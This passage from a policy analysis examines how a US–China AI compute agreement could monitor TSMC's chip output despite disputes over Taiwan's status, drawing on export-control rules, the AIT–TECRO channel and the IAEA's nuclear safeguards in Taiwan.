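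A clause reading "The United States, China and Taiwan shall each admit inspectors to their fabs" would get the promise about Taiwan's fabs from Taipei, the government that can keep it. Beijing would refuse, because its signature beside Taipei's would be strong evidence of Taiwan's separate standing, and no disclaimer would fully undo that. Beijing would also accuse Washington of bad faith. In May 2026 it called respect for the one-China principle an American "international obligation" and a condition of stable relations, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026*. Taipei would welcome the status, but signing a document with Beijing could trigger the three-quarters votes and the referendum that Taiwanese law requires for political agreements. Washington would hesitate too, since it deals with Taipei through AIT and TECRO to avoid treaties of this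 kind.

A clause in which Beijing consents on Taiwan's behalf would suit China best on paper. It might say that China "agrees to the inspection of fabs in its Taiwan region". Beijing already claims this sort of power over Taiwan's participation in international bodies. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 11, 2026*, the ministry said that Taiwan had no right to attend the World Health Assembly without the central government's approval, and that China had decided not to approve its attendance in 2026. An American signature on such a clause would probably matter more to Beijing than the chip counts, because Washington would be endorsing China's claim to Taiwan. If relations soured, Beijing could also withdraw its consent to American inspectors in Hsinchu, and the text Washington had signed would give that withdrawal some legal force.

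The clause also carries a risk for China, which would be in breach of the agreement from the first day if Taipei refused to let the inspectors in. Taipei's foreign ministry says that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan and that neither side is subordinate to the other. Admitting inspectors on Beijing's authority would weaken both claims.

Beijing might settle for less, such as an annex that lists the fabs under "China" or "Taiwan, China" and leaves the practical arrangements to whoever runs the site. China would get its preferred name for Taiwan without having to promise inspectors access, and it could describe Taipei's officials as local authorities carrying out a national commitment. Taipei is unlikely to open its main industry to inspectors under such a label, given that in March 2026 it skipped a high-level World Trade Organization meeting in Cameroon after visa documents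 listed Taiwan as a province of China, according to Xinhua's *One-China principle is political premise for Taiwan's participation in WTO* (2026).

Washington would have its own reasons to object to a treaty annex that put TSMC under "China", which would look very much like a US decision on Taiwan's status. In an old letter to members of the public, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's status remains 'unsettled'*, the State Department said that the United States had not "made any determination as to Taiwan's political status". According to Xinhua, Trump said at the November summit that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". That is not the same as agreeing that Taiwan belongs to China, though Beijing may hope it is a step towards accepting its claim.

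The fourth option is a text that does not name Taiwan and covers, for example, "all facilities that package AI chips for companies of either party". Beijing would neither gain nor concede anything on Taiwan's status. This is the only one of the four texts that all three governments might tolerate. Taipei would resent being the subject of an agreement that never mentions it, but it could still let inspectors in under a separate arrangement with Washington. Beijing might object to that arrangement, as it did to the US–Taiwan trade agreement.

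Avoiding the question of Taiwan's status in a treaty is difficult, because ordinary treaty language depends on whose territory is whose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), does not mention Taiwan in its articles, but it obliges each party to control AI development and AI chips within its "jurisdiction". Beijing would say that TSMC's fabs are legally within China's jurisdiction, while Taipei would say they are within its own. The draft also allows only parties to make the relevant chips, so if Taiwan is neither a party nor part of one, a strict reader could conclude that TSMC has to stop making AI chips.

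Scher and colleagues address this difficulty in their commentary. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection without joining, much as it accepts nuclear inspections. This is sensible, and Beijing could probably ignore such a declaration more easily than any of the clauses that name Taiwan. But the treaty text would also have to be rewritten, since a declaration by Taipei would not clarify whose "jurisdiction" the text refers to.

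### If TSMC's chips counted as Chinese

If Taiwan is part of China for the purposes of a compute agreement, then TSMC's plants there are Chinese facilities, and the accounts would record the chips that leave them as Chinese production. This is an inference from Beijing's claim. Beijing has not made the argument itself, and none of the Chinese texts discusses this consequence.

Suppose the agreement limits each side to 5 million new AI chips a year, and the world makes 11 million. Plants in Taiwan finish 9 million of them, plants in the United States 1 million and plants on the Chinese mainland 1 million. American companies buy 7 million of the Taiwanese chips, Chinese companies buy 1 million, and companies from other countries buy the last million. Plants in the United States and on the mainland sell only to domestic companies. The American companies install 6 million of their 8 million chips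 at home and 2 million in other countries, while the Chinese companies install all of theirs on the mainland. These figures are invented, but the rough proportions are plausible.

| What the agreement counts (millions of chips) | United States | China | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, with Taiwan as part of China | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Production, with Taiwan separate | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| New chips by owner | 8 | 2 | 1 |
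| New chips by location | 6 | 2 | 3 |

If the agreement counts production and treats Taiwan as part of China, China is 5 million chips over its limit and the United States is 4 million under. Yet American companies own 8 million of the new chips and Chinese companies only 2 million. China would be in violation because of processors that Nvidia designed and American data centres run. Counting Taiwan separately avoids this absurd result, but it leaves most of the chips unlimited. Neither side exceeds 5 million because 9 million chips fall outside both totals.

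Treating Taiwan as Chinese territory would also produce odd inspection rights. A US right to inspect fabs in China would cover TSMC's plants in Taiwan, but Beijing has no power to let inspectors into them. A Chinese right to inspect fabs in the United States would cover TSMC's plants in Arizona but not the plants in Taiwan that supply most of the American side's computing power. Under its own claim, Beijing would therefore have no treaty right to inspect the plants that matter most to it. It could answer that no country needs a treaty to inspect its own territory. That follows from Chinese law, but it would not get Chinese officials into TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

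The territorial reading would also affect trade. The MIRI draft requires both the sending and the receiving party to coordinate with the agreement's technical body whenever chips cross a border, and China would be the sending party for most of the chips that Nvidia ships from Taiwan to the United States. The draft also requires Washington and Beijing to agree before anyone transfers chipmaking equipment within or between parties, so Beijing could block new machines for TSMC on the ground that they were going to a Chinese factory.

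The provision that halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is not possible should worry Taipei most. If Taiwan counts as Chinese jurisdiction and Taipei refuses inspectors, China becomes responsible for stopping production there. Beijing could not do so by issuing an order, but it could present pressure on Taiwan's shipping or power supply as enforcement of an agreement that the United States had signed. There is no evidence that Beijing plans to do this, but American lawyers would be careless to leave the argument available.

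Beijing would have its own reasons to avoid the territorial count, and it could do so without giving up its claim to Taiwan. Its officials routinely keep separate figures for Taiwan and the mainland. The white paper gives 2021 output as US$790 billion for Taiwan and US$17.46 trillion for the mainland, and reports US$328 billion of trade between them. The Anti-Secession Law states that "both the mainland and Taiwan belong to one China". An annex that limited China's production quota to "the mainland" would therefore use Beijing's own term. Taipei might dislike the term because it implies a larger China, though Taiwan's Cross-Strait Act uses it too.

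Counting chips by owner or by location is simpler still. Both methods depend on where a chip ends up, so nobody has to say which country made it. In the example, either method puts the American side over its limit and leaves China well below, which at least fairly reflects who has the computing power. The MIRI draft already works this way for existing chips, requiring each party to register its larger clusters with their location, type and quantity, and to update the register at least every 90 days.

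Counting chips by owner requires a rule for subsidiaries and rented chips, and counting them by location requires one for data centres in third countries, which hold 3 million of the chips in the example. Data centres in Taiwan would also raise the question of Taiwan's status again, though for far fewer chips. Production figures would still help catch chips that were never registered. But under either method, TSMC's output would be used to check the two sides' declarations and would not count towards either country's quota, so the parties could share the figure without agreeing on whose output it was.

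### What Chinese officials and scholars have written about inspection

In public, Chinese officials have said much more about controlling AI than about letting foreigners check compliance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects some of the more encouraging statements. One calls for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", which could describe a purely domestic system. In another, from 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries and offered to work on "robust rules" within the UN framework. The preference for the UN fits Beijing's Taiwan policy because Taiwan has no seat there.

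Scholars have come closer to the subject. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues for mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile, so that trust need not depend on goodwill. Dong wants independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and thinks past arms-control inspections offer only limited guidance for AI. Before a company deploys a system, these checks would examine what it can do. The concern for trade secrets would readily apply to a fab as well. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has worked with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, also calls for the two countries to govern AI together.

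No Chinese official or scholar is known to have said whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its own fabs under an AI agreement, or who should admit them to TSMC's fabs. Chinese-language journals may well discuss these questions, so the lack of known statements is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks. It does mean that Chinese negotiators have no public position on fab inspections to retreat from, whereas their position on Taiwan's status is set out in a statute and three white papers, the third from 2022, and a spokesperson repeats it when reporters ask.

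## The case for US-only monitoring with shared results

Under US-only monitoring, American officials or auditors would check TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and Washington would pass the results to Beijing. Beijing would sign nothing with Taipei and no Chinese inspector would enter Taiwan, so neither government would have to retract anything it has said about Taiwan's status.

No government has proposed this, so the steps here are pieced together from existing practice. Washington and Beijing would first agree on what to count, how often and how accurately. The United States would promise to supply the figures, and the agreement would not need to explain how Washington got them. AIT and TECRO would then sign a separate agreement giving American inspectors access to TSMC's records and plants. The inspectors would compare wafer, test, packaging and shipping records and visit production lines at short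 notice. Taipei and TSMC would check a draft summary for secrets, and Washington would then send the agreed totals to Beijing, perhaps every quarter.

Beijing would presumably have questions about the results. If it asked why the March figures were 30,000 dies short, for example, American officials would have to take the question to TSMC, and perhaps to Taipei, and return with an answer. If this happened often, Washington would begin to look like a mediator between Beijing and Taipei, a role it told Taiwan in 1982 that it would not play. Questions about one company's inventory are very different from mediation over Taiwan's future, but it would be prudent to limit them to whether the figures add up.

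### The Taiwan Relations Act and its two offices

Washington already has a legal channel for the access agreement. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, codified as *Taiwan Relations* (2024), requires the president and federal agencies to make any agreement relating to Taiwan through AIT, a nonprofit corporation registered in the District of Columbia. Taiwan's promises must come through a body that the president considers authorised under Taiwan's law to give them. A 1996 executive order names TECRO as that body. If TECRO promised access to TSMC, Washington could accept the promise as binding on Taiwan without recognising a government there.

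The absence of diplomatic relations is no obstacle in American law, because section 4 of the *Taiwan Relations Act* exempts Taiwan from any legal requirement about recognition. The same section kept earlier agreements with Taipei in force, including the basis for American nuclear inspections on the island.

However, the Act does not authorise an inspection agreement. It requires agencies to use AIT for agreements that other laws authorise or require. The administration would still need a legal basis for this one, either in a statute or in the president's foreign affairs powers.

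Several of the Act's provisions would suit an inspection. A federal agency can release staff to work for AIT and must take them back afterwards, and they are not employees of the United States while they work there. A Commerce Department engineer could therefore inspect TSMC while formally employed by a private corporation. The Act also provides for the two offices to receive comparable privileges and immunities, which could help protect inspectors from Taiwan's courts.

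The administration could keep parts of the agreement secret, but not from Congress. The secretary of state has to send Congress the text of every agreement that AIT signs. If the president believes that publishing the text would harm national security, it goes only to the foreign affairs committees of the two houses, under an order of secrecy. An annex listing sensitive buildings might be handled this way. Congress also has the same rights to review and approve the agreement as if a federal agency had made it directly.

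### The 2026 trade agreement as a model

The most recent large agreement of this kind is a trade deal, which the two sides signed in Washington on 12 February, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026). It caps American tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent and promises Taiwan's chips the most favourable treatment under a separate set of national security tariffs.

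The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the United States of America and Taiwan* avoids describing Taiwan as a state. Its parties are two offices, AIT and TECRO. AIT acts through the Office of the US Trade Representative and TECRO through the trade negotiations office of Taiwan's cabinet, each called a "Designated Representative". The agreement refers to "the authorities of the territory represented by" each party, and it defines the territory TECRO represents as the customs area under which Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization. An inspection agreement could use nearly the same language, with the Commerce Department and Taiwan's economics ministry as representatives and the plants listed by address.

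The agreement's unofficial form does little to hide official involvement. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* announces in its title that Jamieson Greer, who holds cabinet rank, was present. China's foreign ministry objected to this kind of involvement when it opposed the deal, repeating its long-standing position that countries with diplomatic relations with China should not conclude agreements with Taiwan that imply sovereignty or have an official character.

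This objection did not stop Beijing from holding the year's three summits with Washington. But a compute agreement would be more awkward for Beijing, because it would be relying on figures from an AIT–TECRO agreement it officially opposed. It could probably condemn that agreement in public and still use the figures, provided that the US–China text did not mention the AIT–TECRO agreement.

Approval in Taiwan takes time. The trade agreement enters into force the day after the two offices notify each other that their internal procedures are complete. Taipei's include a review by the legislature, according to ABS News Service's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), and Lai's party has no majority there. An earlier AIT–TECRO trade agreement, signed in June 2023, took effect only in December 2024. Washington should therefore not promise Beijing a first set of figures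 until Taipei has finished its procedures, because a vote in Taiwan could otherwise put Washington in breach.

The earlier agreement has articles on exchanging confidential information and on compliance visits, and the 2026 text reaffirms them. These articles serve customs enforcement, such as catching companies that evade duties, so they would not cover visits to a packaging line. But they show that Taipei accepts the idea of compliance visits under an agreement between the two offices.

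The 2026 agreement goes much further on export controls. Taipei undertakes to:

- align its export controls with American ones, particularly on semiconductors;
- adopt further measures to stop advanced chips and chipmaking equipment reaching China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- enforce its rules against smuggling with both administrative and criminal penalties;
- extend its controls to intangible technology;
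- make no arrangement for science and technology cooperation with the authorities of "countries of concern", especially in fields such as AI.

The last of these undertakings directly affects who could inspect TSMC. A protocol between Taipei and Beijing on counting AI chips might well count as technology cooperation, so Taipei could sign one only if Washington agreed to overlook the clause. Taipei would not face that problem if it dealt only with AIT. The other undertakings give American officials a reason to ask for better records of where TSMC's chips go, though the stated aim is to keep chips away from China, not to inform China about them.

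It would be a mistake to copy the trade agreement's exit clause, which lets either office end the agreement with six months' notice. Beijing would be reluctant to accept a long-term limit on its own computing power if it could lose its only information about American chips within six months.

### What the foundry rule tells Washington

The United States can regulate some of TSMC's exports because TSMC uses American tools and software. The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to many goods made abroad with American technology, so TSMC needs an American licence to send certain Taiwanese-made chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, therefore already collects some information about TSMC's customers.

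The most relevant requirements are in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. The rule presumes that any logic chip made at roughly 16 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that the presumption applies whenever a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, and that there are three ways to overcome it. The first is for the chip's designer to be approved by BIS or meet its criteria for "authorized" status. The second is for a foundry that packages the chip itself to confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors,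 and the third is for a packaging company on an approved list to confirm this. That list initially had 24 companies, including TSMC.

BIS chose these tests because a foundry knows which process it used and can find out the transistor count, but may not know what the finished chip can do. Contracts can forbid a foundry from studying its customer's design file, and BIS notes that the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway.

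The reporting duty is narrower than the presumption. Foundries must report quarterly on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers, which are companies that BIS has not yet fully vetted and that come from Taiwan or a group of mostly allied countries. Each report identifies the designer, includes a vetting questionnaire, and gives the product names and the quantity sold, which is close to the figure a compute agreement would need.

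But foundries do not have to report on approved designers. The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Those four use most of the world's CoWoS capacity, so the quarterly reports leave out most of the AI chips that TSMC packages. This suits export control, because BIS was looking for unfamiliar companies that might be fronts for Chinese buyers, but a compute agreement would mainly need figures for the familiar ones. BIS reserved the right to require reporting on approved companies that raise security concerns, but extending the requirement to all approved companies would probably take a new rule.

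The foundry rule is still in force. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce a related measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China then wrote to BIS that the announcement had left it unclear whether TSMC still had to make the foundry checks. In April 2026 BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave companies until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. The new chip rule of 19 November 2026 rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also narrows the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

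TSMC responded to the BIS rule change within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain American licences. That leaves most Chinese designers with older processes, at 28 and 40 nanometres. TSMC changes its behaviour quickly when BIS changes a rule, which is a point in favour of using American law to obtain records.

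### The dies that reached Huawei

BIS wrote the foundry rule after a large failure of American export controls. Since 2020, the controls had stopped Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from ordering advanced chips from TSMC. But in October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. The die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, but Washington put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

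In March 2025 Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, put the figure at nearly 3 million. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department's inquiry could cost TSMC US$1 billion or more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the case as the weakness the rule was meant to fix.

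An error of this size would be enormous for a compute agreement. One of these dies is roughly a third as fast as an Nvidia H100. Even if a quarter of 2 million dies failed during packaging, the rest would equal about 500,000 H100s, more than enough for a training run at the looser of the proposed limits.

TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, but it apparently did not know who would end up with the dies. The case therefore doesn't quite prove, as is sometimes claimed, that nobody can keep track of TSMC's output. An inspector who counted every wafer would have reached the right total but still attributed the dies to the wrong company. US-only monitoring would therefore have to include investigating customers as well as counting chips, and customer investigation is where BIS has the most experience.

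The case also shows a limit of American monitoring. The US government had a strong interest in stopping Huawei and legal power over TSMC, yet it learned of the diversion only after a private firm took apart a finished product. Any inspectorate, whatever its nationality, would benefit from buying AI chips on the open market and taking some of them apart.

### Shipping records, end-use checks and a full count

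BIS also learns about chips from licence applications, which give the quantity, the buyer and the destination. Under a January 2026 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China must also certify that making them will not take foundry capacity away from American customers. Officials learn something from this about how Nvidia divides its orders at TSMC. But the certificate is the company's own statement, and it covers only the chips it wants to sell to China.

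American export filings have a more basic gap because they record only goods that leave the United States, while many AI chips go straight from Taiwan to companies that build servers elsewhere. Taiwan's customs service has the best official records of those shipments. Washington would need Taipei to share them, which is another reason to negotiate through AIT and TECRO even if American law could compel TSMC to disclose its own records.

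The difference between shipments and production matters most when stocks are large. Suppose a packaging plant begins a quarter with 200,000 AI dies in stock, receives another 2 million and scraps 50,000. It puts one die in each chip and ships 1.9 million chips. It should have 250,000 dies or unshipped chips left. Shipping records can confirm the 1.9 million, but someone has to inspect the stock and the scrap to find out whether the 250,000 are there. If only 200,000 are there, 50,000 dies are missing, even though every customer received what it ordered.

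BIS export control officers, posted at American missions abroad, carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. They do this even in China, under an understanding the US and Chinese governments reached in 2004. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly, and rate reviewing export documents alone as weak because companies can forge them. An inspector at a data centre typically checks the serial numbers on a sample of chips against the company's declaration. BIS's export records would be a poor substitute for that declaration, because they show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not how many are still in the building.

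Inspectors can be deceived on these visits too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials and test whether the equipment works. The same advice would apply at a packaging plant, where scrapped chips could look much like good ones.

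An end-use check differs from a production count, and BIS would have to build up the skill to count production. It has few staff to spare. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not close its resource gap even if Congress agreed. They suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist, and that methods developed for export control could later help to monitor AI agreements. Private auditors would suit TSMC, which makes more chips than a few visiting officials could track. They would also look less official, so Beijing might find them a little easier to ignore.

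### Whether export-control law can serve a compute agreement

BIS could reasonably argue that it has the authority to issue a reporting rule that helps the United States keep an agreement with China. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose stated purposes include carrying out American foreign policy and meeting international commitments, and such a rule would seem to fit those purposes. BIS could also act quickly, because the Act exempts its rules from the usual requirement to give notice and invite comments first.

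The scope of the law is a bigger problem than its purpose. The Act regulates exports, re-exports and transfers. A half-finished wafer on TSMC's line has not yet been exported, re-exported or transferred, and a die that fails its test and is scrapped may never be. BIS can demand records that relate to an export, and it could make fuller reporting a condition of the licences and exemptions that TSMC's customers depend on. It is much more doubtful that BIS could demand a complete account of a foreign company's production, including wafers for phone chips.

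A lawful American order could still conflict with Taiwan's National Security Act, which restricts who may see the secrets of protected technologies. Washington could order TSMC to disclose information that Taipei had not authorised it to share. It would be better to base access on the AIT–TECRO agreement and use export controls only as a sanction. A company that gave inspectors false records could then lose its licences.

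A scheme that rested on a BIS rule alone would also be fragile. Four months after issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, the bureau announced that it would stop enforcing it. A later administration could drop a reporting rule just as quickly, and Beijing would have no say in the decision. An act of Congress would be harder to obtain but would last longer, and it could also deal with confidentiality.

### Sending companies' data to Beijing

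Nvidia and its competitors give information to TSMC and BIS on the understanding that neither will pass it on. Under the Export Control Reform Act, officials must withhold licence applications and similar information from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The secretary could perhaps make that finding for an agreement with China. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. The safest course would be for Congress to expressly authorise the transfer and specify which figures it covers.

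The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal employees, but people who work for AIT legally are not. Inspectors on loan to AIT might therefore escape the main American penalty for leaking what they had seen. Taiwan's National Security Act would still apply to them, unless the access agreement gave them immunity. That agreement should therefore contain its own secrecy rules and penalties.

Washington could reduce the risk by sending Beijing only totals, though these still reveal a good deal when a few companies buy nearly everything. If the report gave the number of AI chips packaged in a quarter, anyone could make a fair guess at Nvidia's share by subtracting estimates for AMD, Google and Amazon. Converting all the chips into H100 equivalents would hide the mix of products and suit an agreement that limits computing power. Delaying the figures by six months would make them less useful to competitors,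 but also to Beijing, since a 100-day training run could start and finish before they arrived.

Quarterly totals are the safest figures to share but also the least convincing, because Beijing would need yield and scrap records to test them, and those are the secrets TSMC most wants to keep. US-only monitoring does not resolve this conflict, and it is unclear whether Beijing would believe the totals alone.

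### Whether Taipei would agree to the sharing

Taipei has accepted a great deal of American influence over its chip exports, as the trade agreement shows, but it may not accept this arrangement as easily. Under the export-control clauses, Taiwan is to help keep technology from China, a goal Lai's government shares. Monitoring for a compute agreement would send information about Taiwan's most important company to Beijing, which threatens the island, and the opposition could fairly ask what Taiwan was getting in return.

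The trade agreement offers one modest incentive by allowing Washington to consider Taiwan's cooperation on security when it administers US export controls and reviews investments. Taipei would probably want something firmer, along with control over the data. It could ask to see each report before Washington sent it, and to exclude yields and anything that identified a particular building. It might also insist on the right to suspend the sharing during a military crisis without ending American access to the plants. Washington could accept most of this without giving up much, though Beijing would dislike a right to suspend sharing just when it most wanted the figures.

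Publishing the totals would be a simple way to reduce the political difficulty. Companies listed in Taiwan, including TSMC, already publish their revenue every month. If an American auditor certified a quarterly figure for AI computing power and TSMC published it, no government would be passing Taiwanese data to Beijing. TSMC's customers would have to accept that their competitors could read the figure. Taipei would still have to authorise the release, but it could defend a public statistic to voters far more easily than a confidential report to the Chinese government.

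## The case for a third-party inspectorate, and the nuclear precedent

If only the US monitored TSMC, Beijing would have to rely on its main rival for every figure. A third-party inspectorate is an international or neutral body that inspects on behalf of both the US and China. Its staff would visit TSMC's plants under an agreement with Taipei and send the same report to Washington and Beijing.

Taiwan already has a third-party inspectorate for its nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have worked in Taiwan since the 1960s, and they kept coming after the UN gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971 and after Washington ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979.

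Taiwan already follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from outside, having declared itself bound by it. Scher and colleagues had this precedent in mind when they suggested, in the MIRI draft, that Taiwan declare itself bound by the proposed agreement without joining it.

### Taiwan's place in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, a Coalition Technical Body coordinates the monitoring and answers to an Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. The council appoints the technical body's director-general, funds the body and approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another party considers suspicious. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

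This is hard to reconcile with Article I's rule that only parties may make AI chips, because Taiwan would not become a party by merely declaring itself bound. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties, so TSMC could lose access to the Dutch lithography machines it needs for its newest processes. The draft lets the council invite other parties to its debates but does not provide for inviting non-parties. The council may also cap the yearly output of AI chips, which in practice would largely mean deciding how many TSMC can make.

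The draft's commentary describes the right to make and hold chips as an incentive to join, but that incentive does nothing for Taiwan if it cannot join. The drafters could fix this fairly easily by treating any authority that accepts inspection as a party for the purposes of Articles I and VI. Without such a provision, Taiwan would take on the duties of a party with only the rights of a non-party, and no government in Taipei could defend that to voters.

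It is also unclear how neutral the technical body would be. The larger training runs that the draft permits require written approval from on-site inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC". The draft leaves the methods for monitoring chip plants to an annex. If the annex copied the rule for training runs, Chinese officials would work inside TSMC's packaging plants, and Taiwan's restrictions on visitors from the mainland would apply to them in full. IAEA inspectors work for the agency, whatever their nationality, so the nuclear arrangement is a better model for Taiwan than the draft's rule for training runs.

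### What Taipei signed in 1969 and 1971

Two agreements govern safeguards in Taiwan, and both name the Taiwanese party as "the Government of the Republic of China". The older one, INFCIRC/133, is between Taipei and the IAEA. The agency's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969) shows that they signed it in Vienna on 13 October 1969 to cover a research reactor that Taipei intended to buy from Canada. Taipei promised not to use the reactor, or any nuclear material produced in it, for a military purpose. The agreement remains in force until the agency has ended safeguards on the reactor and its material. Canada could report shipments but was not a party, and the agreement stayed in force after Canada recognized Beijing in 1970.

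The second agreement, INFCIRC/158, is the more useful model because it has three parties: the IAEA, Taipei and Washington. The United States had agreed in 1955 to supply Taiwan with nuclear material and equipment on condition that it could check how Taiwan used them. American officials carried out the first inspections, according to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission. INFCIRC/158 transferred the inspections to the IAEA.

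The safeguards agreement, published in full in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), relies on an inventory of the material, equipment and facilities under safeguards. Washington and Taipei jointly notify the agency of each transfer, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The agency then has 30 days to add the items to the inventory or say that it cannot safeguard them. The inventory also includes any facility while it holds or processes listed material, and any other nuclear material that passes through American-supplied equipment.

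Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium, and Taipei has to report how much. The plutonium comes under safeguards as soon as it is produced, even if Taipei hasn't reported it. If the agency and Taipei disagree about the amount, the agency's figure applies until they agree.

Washington suspended its right to apply safeguards to anything on Taiwan's list. If the IAEA's Board of Governors decides that the agency can no longer ensure that an item is not serving a military purpose, the item automatically comes off the list and the United States regains that right. The agency may also give Washington its information about the item. INFCIRC/133 has no such fallback, because no other government is a party to it.

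If Taipei breaks the agreement and does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can apply the penalties in the agency's statute, which include reporting the case to the UN Security Council.

Most of these provisions have a plausible equivalent for chips, though nobody has drafted one.

| | Nuclear agreement | Possible chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | IAEA, Taipei, Washington | Inspectorate, TECRO, AIT |
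| Items listed | Supplied material and equipment, and plutonium made with them | Packaging lines, AI dies and finished AI chips |
| Regular reports | Transfers, and plutonium produced | Wafers started, good dies, scrap and chips shipped |
| If the parties dispute a quantity | The agency's figure applies for the time being | The inspectorate's figure applies for the time being |
| If inspectors cannot do their work | American inspection rights revive | American inspectors take over |

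The rule on disputed quantities would be especially useful. If a fab declared a yield of 70 per cent and inspectors estimated 75 per cent, the inspectorate would count the disputed dies as working until TSMC showed that they had failed.

Under the fallback, American inspectors alone would do the monitoring if the neutral inspectorate broke down. That would suit Washington and probably Taipei. Beijing would object to depending on American figures again, and it might ask for a right to suspend its own limits in that case. The request seems reasonable, but such a right would give Beijing a motive to make the inspectorate fail if it ever wanted to escape the limits.

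### How the inspections outlasted diplomatic recognition

The present three-way agreement was signed on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758. It replaced an earlier agreement. Taiwan's regulator and Kassenova (2011), in *A ‘Black Hole’ in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*, give the earlier agreement's date, 1964. The agency's Board had approved the request in February 1971, while Taipei still had its UN seat. By the time the director-general, Sigvard Eklund, signed the agreement, the UN had expelled Taipei's representatives.

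Days later the Board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China in the agency. The IAEA did not cancel its agreements with Taipei. It has since treated its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental, although a government signed both agreements.

When Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act kept the American side of the arrangement in force, and the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) took over the contacts. By the late 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was working with AIT on joint research into reactor safety.

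The three-way agreement lasts as long as the US–Taiwan agreement on nuclear cooperation, which it defines to include any "new superseding agreement". That phrase became important in 2014, when AIT and TECRO concluded a new cooperation agreement. The IAEA's inspections under INFCIRC/158 now depend on that agreement between two unofficial offices. The 2014 agreement also commits Taiwan not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb.

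Inspections in Taiwan continued after Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984. When Beijing joined the NPT in 1992, it declared that Taipei's signature and ratification of that treaty were "illegal and null and void", but it did not interfere with the inspections. This is the most encouraging part of the nuclear precedent for a compute agreement, because it shows that Beijing can tolerate inspectors checking a promise it says Taipei had no right to make.

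The history is slightly less encouraging for the MIRI proposal. Scher and colleagues write that Taiwan adheres to the NPT "without having signed it", but Kassenova notes that Taipei ratified the treaty in 1970, before it lost its UN seat. So when Taiwan says it considers itself bound, it is repeating a commitment it made as a party. The inspectors' rights come from the two safeguards agreements. A Taiwanese declaration about AI chips would have no earlier commitment to repeat, and it would give inspectors no rights unless Taipei also signed a more detailed agreement.

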